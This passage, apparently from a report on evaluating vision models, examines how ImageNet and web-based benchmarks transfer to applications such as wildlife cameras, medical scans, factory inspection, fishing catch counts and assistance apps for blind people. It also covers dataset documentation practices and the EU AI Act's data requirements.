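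Like ImageNet, ImageNot consists of about a million web pictures of things with English names, with equal numbers of each. This matters to a user whose data has none of these properties, such as a clinic with 200 scans. Features learned from ImageNet worked notably better on CIFAR-10 than features learned from ImageNot, so two datasets can be about equally good for ranking designs but unequal for pre-training.

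### Images collected for a use

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 datasets in Kornblith's earlier study had come from the web. They repeated the experiment with six datasets that domain experts had assembled for a specific application, and fine-tuned 19 models whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57 to 83 per cent. Across all 19 there was a clear trend, because the weakest ImageNet models also did badly elsewhere. Among the models above 70 per cent, most of it disappeared:

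| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a camera-trap picture | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Detect melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diagnose disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

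A flat line can also mean that a task is nearly solved. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every model above 60 per cent on ImageNet was right more than 98.5 per cent of the time. On the eye scans, models could still improve a good deal, but choosing a better ImageNet network did not help. Those models were scored with a form of kappa, which measures agreement with clinicians' grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With larger pictures, extra training data and more random alteration of the images, an older network, ResNet-50, scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winner of a public competition on the same data had reached 0.936.

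The winner of the cassava competition reported accuracies of 89.5 per cent for EfficientNet, 89.4 for MobileNet and 88.8 for a Vision Transformer. MobileNet's designers made it for phones, and it ranks well below the other two on ImageNet. Someone building an app for farmers could use it and lose almost no accuracy, but would have had reason to reject it if they had chosen by ImageNet ranking.

Fang and colleagues also mention three medical imaging studies, one of them by Raghu and colleagues (2019), in which newer networks with better ImageNet results brought only limited gains. Tuggener and colleagues (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 randomly chosen network designs from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but tended to do badly on one called Powerline. According to Fang and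 colleagues, the relationship between ImageNet results and results on the other datasets in that study was closer when the networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet.

The camera-trap result in the table was measured on pictures from cameras that had also supplied training pictures. A reserve that installs new cameras needs a stricter test, because models trained at one location often fail at another. The organisers of the iWildCam competitions therefore split the pictures by camera, to test models on locations absent from the training data. WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, covers tissue slides and satellite images as well as camera traps.

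### Why the two groups of studies disagree

The 16 networks that Kornblith and his colleagues compared scored between 71.6 and 80.8 per cent on ImageNet, about the range in which Fang and colleagues found almost no gain, so a wider range of models in the earlier study does not explain the different results. Range does help to explain why the ImageNot result looks so strong, since that comparison includes AlexNet and other early designs that score far below the rest. Similarly, Beyer and colleagues found a weaker link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on their corrected labels among the best models.

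Fine-tuning explains a little more of the difference in results. Recht and his colleagues tested models without further training, so a model that had learned more from ImageNet kept its advantage. Fine-tuning lets a weaker model learn what the new task requires and catch up. But the networks in the 2018 study were also fine-tuned, and the correlation was still 0.96.

The remaining explanation is the images themselves, because Fang and colleagues ruled out several others. Their training sets were about as large as those in the earlier study. The number of categories was not the cause either, because their procedure reproduced the earlier study's strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. They also measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two collections of images, and found that the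 application datasets were further away than the web datasets.

Similarity to ImageNet's images does not fully explain which tasks benefit from better ImageNet models. The task using microscope images of proteins gained most, although those images look nothing like ordinary photographs. The task using photographs of cassava leaves, taken with an inexpensive camera, gained almost nothing. A developer therefore cannot tell from a few pictures whether the ImageNet ranking will hold.

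Fang and colleagues found a better guide than ImageNet accuracy. For five of the six tasks, a model's average result on the other application datasets helped to predict its result on that task, even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy. They propose this average as a benchmark. It would still be general, since it serves no single user, but its tasks would be ones that somebody needed done.

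### Models trained on the web

Many developers now start from vision-language models, such as CLIP or newer systems that can also answer questions about a picture. These models' broad training has made some older tests less useful. ImageNet-C, for example, is a copy of ImageNet's validation pictures with added blur, noise and similar faults. It was a fair test of unfamiliar conditions for models trained only on clean pictures, but LAION, a dataset used to train some vision-language models, contains many blurred ones.

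In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six image distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures with similar colours, and another brightens and darkens alternate squares. They applied each at five strengths to pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as cats, chairs and boats. They tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best people. Scores varied more between models than on older tests of this kind, with a standard deviation of about 27 points instead of 10.

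Broad training can make a model resilient to conditions that nobody prepared it for. But the pictures in LAION-C show everyday objects that the models recognize well, and no camera produces pictures like these.

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, assembled a test much closer to applications. They took 100 datasets from a website where people share data for practical vision tasks, including X-rays, aerial pictures, documents and factory parts. A model has to find each object and draw a box around it. The metric, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for finding the right objects with few false alarms. The best model that received only the category names was GroundingDINO, which finds objects from a written description. Robicheaux and colleagues also fine-tuned it with ten examples per category:

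| Kind of image | Category names only | After ten examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 |
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 33.3 |

On an older collection from the same website, GroundingDINO had scored 49.2 without any examples. The difference is large partly because Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately looked for concepts that are rare on the web and names that mean little without context, such as acronyms. These scores therefore do not estimate performance on a typical application. The gain from ten examples is more informative. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team raised the score from 33.3 to 50.1, also with a few examples per category.

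Their checks of earlier results show how much the form of a test can affect scores. Qwen2.5-VL's developers had reported that the vision-language model scored 43.1 on the older collection, but they had given it only the names of objects that were in each picture. When it received the full list of categories, its score fell to 30.9. A factory inspector does not know in advance which defects a part has, so the lower score is the relevant one.

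Robicheaux and colleagues also trained six versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, on each of the 100 datasets. The six versions' scores ranged from 37.4 to 51.5 on COCO and from 54.9 to 56.5 on the application datasets. The order was the same apart from one tie, so COCO met Hardt's standard. But the gap between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 14 points to less than two, so a buyer who paid for faster hardware to run the largest version would have gained very little.

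The ImageNet ranking is also less reliable for vision-language models than for the older designs. *LOVM* (2023) compares ways to predict which of these models will do best on a dataset without testing them on it. Ranking them by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every dataset, so it misses changes in the actual order between datasets.

### Wildlife

Camera traps often have no internet connection, so they need models small enough to run on site. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) compared four small general models with BioCLIP, a much smaller model trained on pictures of living things. The models had to choose among 96 species, first in clear photographs from a nature website and then in camera-trap pictures.

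| Model | Clear photographs | Camera-trap pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% |

Guessing would give about 1 per cent, so the general models had learned a fair amount about species without being deliberately taught. They were still far behind the specialist. Some of that gap comes from unusable answers rather than poor knowledge of animals, because Qwen3-VL 2B gave no usable answer for nearly half of the camera-trap pictures, while BioCLIP always has to choose a species. Every model scored 11 to 23 points lower in the field. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to blur, poor light and partly visible animals, since the models also got worse at naming the broader family. When they asked the general models to name a species without a list, 6 to 10 per cent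 of the answers were species that do not exist.

The test sets were small, and the team did not try the largest commercial models. In a larger study, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy varied widely between sites. They tested BioCLIP's successor at 546 cameras and gave it a list of the species to expect at each. Without further training, it was more than 90 per cent accurate at 161 cameras, but only 50 to 80 per cent accurate at 162 others. Predicting which of these groups a new camera will fall into is still an open problem.

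Fine-tuning on a site's own pictures did not reliably improve accuracy. Jeon and colleagues trained the model on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the following period, as a reserve would have to. At the 20 cameras for which they give detailed results, average accuracy fell from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. Some species had barely appeared in the earlier pictures, and both the animals and the background changed with the seasons. A method that adjusts fewer of the model's parameters and gives rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2 per cent. These figures cover only part of a reserve's problem, because the team had already removed pictures in which a detector found no animal.

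### Medical images

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and five general AI models on 50 difficult X-rays and other scans. Qualified radiologists scored 83 per cent, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. Within months, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that the newer model scored 51 per cent on the same cases, and developers have released stronger models since.

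On 50 cases, the lead of 51 over 45 per cent is about three correct diagnoses, so it could easily be due to chance. The improvement over GPT-5 is less likely to be. Datta and colleagues chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often these models are right about an ordinary chest X-ray. A hospital would also want to know whether a model can flag its own doubtful cases for a doctor. The same laboratory tested this in a second version of the exam, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

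In wildlife recognition a specialist model beat small general ones, but in medicine the largest general models have sometimes beaten specialist ones. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on brain images, general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat were better at diagnosis than models with extra medical training, which mainly helped with details such as the type of scan. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports moderate accuracy on brain tumours, mixed results on tissue slides and a considerable improvement over GPT-4o on mammograms. It concludes that GPT-5 is not quite ready for independent clinical use.

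The tasks help explain why these results differ so much from the score of 2.1 for medical images in Roboflow100-VL. Naming a disease and drawing a box around the affected tissue are different abilities, and web pages discuss diagnoses far more often than they mark the exact edge of a lesion. GroundingDINO is also a different kind of model from GPT-5.

### Satellite images and factory inspection

Results on satellite images are similar to those on the 100 Roboflow datasets. In *Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about buildings and cities, some of which called for numerical estimates. General models struggled without further training, and models made for satellite images did only modestly better. Fine-tuning on a limited amount of data improved the results substantially. Some apparent failures may come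 from the tests, however. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks were made for models trained on a fixed list of categories. Some of the categories look alike, which makes them hard to tell apart for a model given only their names.

Factory inspection is perhaps the clearest case of training on web data serving a use that nobody planned for. Engineers have adapted CLIP to find defects in products it was not trained on, by comparing a picture with descriptions of a normal and a damaged object. This suits new products, whose defects may not have been photographed yet. Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026) write in *GenAU* that such methods detect and locate defects well but give little information about the type of defect. However, *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, does not describe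 marking a defect's exact position as a solved problem.

Some of the remaining errors occur because models shrink images before processing them. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), most vision-language models reduce a picture to 336 by 336 pixels or fewer. Shrinking a 640 by 640 inspection image to 336 by 336 reduces a scratch six pixels wide to about three. The lost detail matters little for recognising a dog that fills the frame, so a model can do very well on ImageNet and still miss the scratch.

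## Judging and building datasets for a given application

A buyer who wants to know how well a model will do on their own images can list what the application requires, compare existing datasets with that list, and test the model on a sample of those images. The first two steps need no computing and can rule out a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

### Counting fish from a boat

Suppose a fisheries agency has cameras above the sorting tables of 200 fishing boats and wants software to count the catch by species. It should write its requirements before it looks at any datasets. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, warn that people may otherwise adjust their requirements to fit a dataset that already exists. They recommend asking who will make decisions with the data and whom these decisions will affect, along with what,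 where, when and why. The agency's answers might look like this:

| Question | The agency's answer | What an existing dataset would need |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Whether to close a fishing ground because the catch of a species has reached its limit | Labels that allow counting, not just "fish" |
| What is the target population? | Every fish that crosses a sorting table on the 200 boats in a year | Pictures from all seasons, by day and night |
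| Which categories? | Twelve commercial species, one protected species, "other fish" and "not a fish" | The same species, under scientific names |
| Which cameras and places? | Fixed cameras looking down on wet fish, with hands in the way | A similar view, and video as well as stills |
| What do errors cost? | A wrong count may close a ground needlessly or let boats overfish it | Separate results for each species |

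Video matters because the software must count each fish once, even when it appears in many frames, and unrelated photographs cannot test this.

ImageNet would be unsuitable as a test set because its categories and camera angles don't match the agency's application. For example, it includes pictures of anglers holding up their catch. A dataset made for another agency, such as the one for NOAA Fisheries, would be better, but it might cover different species or show live fish under water. The agency could still start from a model pre-trained on either dataset, since a dataset can be useful for training even if it is unsuitable for testing.

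Whatever the model learned from, the agency needs to test it on pictures from its own boats. If the test images are independent, the number required is

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the accuracy the agency expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For an accuracy near 90 per cent and a margin of 3 points, this gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384.2, or about 385 images.

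Frames from one fishing trip are not independent, because they share the weather, the dirt on the lens and much of the catch. A correlation ρ expresses how much more alike the model's results are within a trip than between trips. With m frames from each trip, the agency needs

n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

frames. For 20 frames per trip and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9 and the total about 1,115. The agency can choose between labelling more frames and visiting more trips:

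| Frames per trip | Frames needed | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 538 | 108 |
| 20 | 1,115 | 56 |
| 100 | 4,188 | 42 |

Going from 20 to 100 frames per trip nearly quadruples the labelling and saves only 14 trips. With a correlation of 0.1, the agency would need at least 39 trips, however many frames it labelled from each. The correlation is also a guess until somebody has labelled a few trips. If it turned out to be 0.3, the agency would need 129 trips at 20 frames each.

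The trips in the test set should be chosen at random from the whole year, excluding boats that supplied training pictures, much as WILDS tests models on camera-trap locations that were not in their training data. The minimum acceptable accuracy should be set before testing. A measured accuracy of 90 per cent with a margin of error of 3 points is compatible with a true accuracy of 87 per cent, which may be too low for the application.

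High accuracy does not guarantee good counts. Suppose that 1,000 fish include 20 of the protected species and 980 of a common one that looks similar. The model recognises 90 per cent of the protected fish and 97 per cent of the common ones, and mistakes the rest for each other. Its overall accuracy is almost 97 per cent, but it counts about 47 protected fish (18 correctly identified and about 29 common ones misidentified), more than twice the true number.

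If the agency knows these error rates, it can correct the count with the method that the nature reserve used for its empty pictures. It solves 0.90w + 0.03(1 − w) = 0.0474 and finds that w, the share of protected fish, is 2 per cent. The correction is sensitive to small changes in the error rates. If the model began mistaking 4 per cent of the common fish for protected ones instead of 3, the corrected count would be 31 rather than 20. The agency therefore has to know the error rates precisely, but a random sample of 1,115 fish would contain only about 22 protected ones, so it would have to search extra footage for more.

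Once the system is running, the agency will accumulate records such as inspectors' corrections, and may want to use them to test the system. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that data from real operation do not automatically support conclusions about how well a system works. Their main example is US crash reports for self-driving cars, which do not account for the distance each company's cars have driven. A company with more cars on the road may therefore report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state what they are measuring, how many opportunities for error there were, under what conditions, who recorded the events and what the comparison is. Who records the events could easily be a problem on the fishing boats. If inspectors check only the pictures in which the software has found a protected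 fish, their records will contain its false alarms but none of the protected fish it missed.

### What the paperwork records

To fill in the last column of its table, the agency needs to know how the makers of a dataset collected it. *Datasheets for Datasets* borrows its idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish the operating characteristics of every component. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several would help the agency directly: whether the images are a sample of a larger set, how the makers checked that the sample is representative, what equipment they used, over what period they collected the data, and whether they kept the raw files.

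*Datasheets for Datasets* proposes a form whose questions were revised over about a year, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so they were spread through the form. Questions were also reworded to discourage yes-or-no answers. The paper doesn't present a completed form as proof that a dataset contains or measures what its makers say it does.

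A datasheet mainly helps strangers understand a dataset. Hutchinson and colleagues, a team at Google, focus on the people who commission and build one. They argue that building a dataset is a kind of engineering and should leave the same trail of documents as building software:

| Document | Questions it answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs data, and for what? What properties must it have? |
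| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will a new one meet the requirements, and with what compromises? |
| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and what went differently from the plan? |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Could it cause unforeseen harm? |
| Maintenance plan | How will someone find and correct errors and outdated data? |

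The testing report should ideally give each requirement in the specification a pass or a fail, so the requirements need to be checkable, such as "at least 50 fish of each species, from at least ten boats" rather than "a good range of fish". A team can run the same test on a dataset that someone else built for another purpose. If the dataset passes, Hutchinson and colleagues see little reason to build a new one.

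It is much less clear how often people fill in or read these documents. *Datasheets for Datasets* reports early adoption: a few academic teams published datasheets, Microsoft, Google and IBM started internal trials, and Google released a shorter "data card" with Open Images. This evidence comes from the paper that proposed datasheets, and it doesn't include a count of datasets with and without one. According to the paper, dataset makers will write datasheets only if the work fits their existing routines, and obstacles include the time required and the risk of revealing company secrets.

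Documentation also can't help a developer who never sees it, as can easily happen when people download a pre-trained model instead of the dataset.

### VizWiz: photographs and questions from blind people

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark began with a question about commercial software, whereas the VizWiz dataset came from an app that people were already using. From May 2011, the app let blind people take a picture with their phone, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from crowd workers or other sources. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) made a dataset from the questions that users had agreed to share.

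"VizWiz Grand Challenge: Answering Visual Questions from Blind People" compares its dataset, collected through an app that blind people used to ask about photos they had taken, with 14 earlier datasets of questions about images. The earlier datasets mostly took their images from existing collections such as COCO, and their questions were typed by paid workers or generated automatically, so nobody asking needed the answer. Because the VizWiz data came from the app, it differed from the earlier data in nearly every way.

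The photographers could not check their pictures, so many of the images are blurred, dark or badly framed, or have a finger over the lens. For 28 per cent of the images, at least two of the ten annotators said the quality was too poor to answer the question. The questions are conversational, and the most common is "What is this?" Some recordings started late or ran on. One question reads "oven set to thanks?", which a person can still interpret.

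Gurari and colleagues let annotators answer "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it did not show what the person wanted to know. Most earlier datasets lacked these labels. At least half of the annotators chose one of them for 28.6 per cent of the questions. An assistant for blind people has to recognise such cases, because asking for another photograph is better than guessing confidently about a medicine bottle.

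Collecting data from real users also raised privacy problems. The team had the recordings transcribed to remove people's voices, and excluded 14,796 of the 48,169 shared questions. About half of the excluded entries had no usable question. Crowd workers and experts removed the other 7,319 for reasons such as visible faces, addresses, financial statements and nudity, or because they suspected that a blurred picture contained something private. The published dataset has 31,173 questions, about 2,200 fewer than these exclusions would leave.

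Removing this content protects people but makes the dataset less representative of real use. The team filtered out prescriptions and addressed mail, among other things, and a blind person may particularly want help with both. Gurari and colleagues suggest creating artificial examples to fill the gap.

The main metric came from an earlier dataset. In its simplest form, an answer scores

min(k/3, 1)

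where k is the number of annotators who gave the same answer, so agreeing with three of them earns full marks. Because many answers are longer than one word, the team also used three metrics for comparing phrases. They added a second task as well, predicting whether a question can be answered at all.

They then tested three designs that had done well on VQA 2.0, a general dataset of questions about COCO pictures:

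| Training data | Score on VizWiz |
|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 only | 0.134 to 0.145 |
| VQA 2.0, then VizWiz | 0.466 to 0.475 |
| VizWiz only | 0.465 to 0.469 |
| People, for comparison | 0.75 |

Training on the general dataset first brought almost no benefit here. The score of about 0.14 looks like a failure to recognise blurred objects, but the breakdown by type of answer suggests another cause. For one of the three designs, the score on unanswerable questions rose from 0.070 to 0.781 after fine-tuning. Such questions make up 34.6 per cent of the data in this breakdown, so they contributed

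0.346 × (0.781 − 0.070) ≈ 0.25

of a total gain of 0.33, or about three quarters. The general models chose from the 3,000 most common answers in VQA 2.0, which include only 824 of the 3,000 most common in VizWiz. Most of the gap therefore came from what the models could answer, and less of it from what they could see. On questions that called for something other than a number, a "yes" or "no", or "unanswerable", fine-tuning only raised the score from 0.142 to 0.275.

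Although the dataset started from a real use, its metric does not account for how much harm an error could cause. It gives a wrong answer about pills the same score as a wrong answer about the colour of a shirt. It also scores "unanswerable", when given for a question that could be answered, like any other mistake, although that response is usually safer than a wrong dose.

Researchers have since used VizWiz outside its original application. *V-ITI* (2025), a paper on reducing invented details in models' answers, lists it among general benchmarks. VizWiz is still harder than VQA 2.0, which uses ordinary pictures. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) reports that BLIP-2, a vision-language model, had an F-score of 71.7 on VizWiz and 87.5 on VQA 2.0.

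Meanwhile, the use itself has changed. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app described each picture, and participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 diary entries, sometimes to identify medicines or check food for allergens. The descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but the app answered 22.2 per cent of the follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8 per cent. Some errors were hard to notice, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

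GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates do not describe current assistants. The participants were also all experienced users of such apps. The study still identifies something that VizWiz cannot test, because each VizWiz example has one picture and one question. *Context-VQA* (2023) adds early evidence that the kinds of questions people ask about an image also depend on the context in which they see it. A new dataset for this use would need whole conversations and some record of what the person was trying to do.

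### RealityBench: proof of work on roofs and cars

Solar installers and car mechanics photograph their work to prove they did it and to record details such as serial numbers. In *REALITYBENCH*, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether vision-language models could help. They work at a company, Relantic, and consider field trials the most realistic test but an expensive one. Existing archives of such photographs are hard to access, and a single label may cover thousands of pictures.

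The team therefore built eleven scenes in 3D graphics software and rendered them to look like phone photos, with occasional missed focus and camera shake. The software stores the position of every object, so it can calculate the correct answer to a question such as how far a solar panel stands above the roof.

The application also led to an unusual task, judging whether a photograph would be acceptable as evidence. An installer may need a sharp close-up of a particular bolt, so a beautiful picture of the whole roof would not be acceptable. People disagree about such judgements. Perrault and colleagues adjusted their scoring program to match human raters, and it agreed with the majority on 82 per cent of 95 new frames. They excluded frames whose verdict depended on vague wording, such as "arm's length".

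In a test of 26 models on 1,378 frames, the models read labels and number plates very well, but on average they read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch only 11 per cent of the time. The best model did so 36 per cent of the time. The models also described upright tape measures as tilted 75 per cent of the time. A model's score for reading text did not reliably predict its score for judging small parts and positions, so a buyer would learn little from an average of the two. On acceptability, the best model had an F-score of 0.61, about the same as a single person's 0.59.

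Results on rendered pictures may not hold for real ones. Perrault and colleagues had real photographs for three questions: reading a tape measure, naming the visible side of a car and rating the severity of damage. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between scores on rendered and real pictures was between 0.63 and 0.79, which supports using the benchmark to shortlist models for those three questions. They had no matching photographs for the other questions or for the acceptability task. They also based the tasks on ones that models had done badly in the field, so the scores probably understate how well models would do on ordinary paperwork.

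### How often researchers test in applications

*AR as an Evaluation Playground* (Ganj, Zhao and Guo, 2026) presents ARCADE, a platform for testing vision models in augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a camera's view. One example compares two models that estimate distances, DepthAnything V2 and ZoeDepth. DepthAnything V2's error was about 25 per cent lower on a standard benchmark, but both models overestimated distances in a test scene, and a virtual teapot looked unnaturally close to the camera.

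In a user study, Ganj and colleagues asked 11 doctoral students and four undergraduates about their usual methods. Only seven said that they usually tested models in real-world scenarios. The others named engineering effort as the main barrier, and the researchers also mention lack of knowledge. Participants tended to doubt that leaderboard rankings carry over to applications, rating their agreement at 2.6 out of 5 on average.

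The study is a weak guide to how common application testing is. It had only 15 participants, so the margin of error on 47 per cent would be about 25 points even if they had been a random sample of researchers. They were all students, and the people questioning them had built a tool to reduce engineering effort. The study also does not cover companies' product teams. Its account of the barriers is more plausible, because building an app to test one model clearly takes longer than downloading a benchmark.

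Local tests can have faulty labels too. In another of the team's experiments, opening the curtains in a room raised one measure of a model's error by 40 per cent, although the camera and the scene had not moved. The daylight had interfered with the sensor that supplied the distances used as labels.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require the data for high-risk AI systems to suit their intended use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training, validating and testing these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as error-free and complete as possible in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system is meant to be used, as far as that purpose requires.

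Developers must also examine their design choices, where the data came from, how annotators labelled it, what it is supposed to measure, and what is missing from it. Datasheets and requirements specifications cover similar questions. For personal data, developers must also consider why it was originally collected, a requirement that would cause difficulty for anyone relying on faces gathered from the web for research.

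The Act does not ban general datasets. A combination of datasets can meet the requirements, so a developer could presumably pre-train on web pictures and add images from the intended setting. If a system is trained and tested on data from that setting, authorities should presume that it complies with the relevant data requirement, according to *Recital 122*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

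None of this is binding yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and some kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest. Article 10 doesn't specify a number of images or a test for "sufficiently representative", so developers will have to justify calculations like the fishing agency's themselves.

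### The price of starting from a use

PASCAL's organisers downloaded half a million photographs in a few hours, whereas VizWiz spent four years collecting questions from 11,000 users of an app and then had to discard almost a third of the questions. Few hospitals or farms could run a project like VizWiz, so requiring a separate large dataset for every use would leave many of them with no model.

An organisation spends much less if it builds only the test set. The fishing agency needs 1,115 frames from cameras that are already on the boats. Luccioni and Rolnick paid ecologists 75 cents a picture to check ImageNet's animals, and at that rate checking the agency's labels would cost about $840. Identifying each fish from scratch would cost more, as would finding enough of the protected species, but both would cost far less than a large training set. For training, the agency can start from a general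 model and add a modest number of its own pictures, since even ten examples per category helped a great deal on the Roboflow datasets.

A small test gives a less precise result, which is a drawback for comparing models that are close together but matters less for deciding whether a model is good enough. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.2 points with 100,000 test images and 3 points with the agency's sample. But models lost 11 to 14 points even when researchers repeated ImageNet's own procedure with new Flickr pictures. For deciding whether a model is good enough, a 3-point margin of error on the right boats is better than an unknown error as large as the one found with ImageNet.

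Separate datasets also make research harder to compare. If 200 fishing agencies each had a private test set, they would struggle as much as geospatial researchers do to tell which model is best. They could agree on a common set of pictures for the species they have in common and keep local pictures for their own decisions. Privacy and commercial secrecy will prevent some of this sharing. Rendered scenes like Relantic's avoid that problem, but somebody still has to check them against real photographs.

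A dataset made for one use can also outlast it, as VizWiz's single questions have. General datasets become outdated too, as their pictures of iPods show, but nobody has to predict how they will be used, as with CLIP in factory inspection. This is a good reason to keep training general models on varied pictures. For test sets, a maintenance plan can partly solve the problem if it names who will check whether the use has changed and includes money to pay them. The fishing agency would need new test pictures whenever it changed its cameras, and probably whenever a new species moved into its waters.
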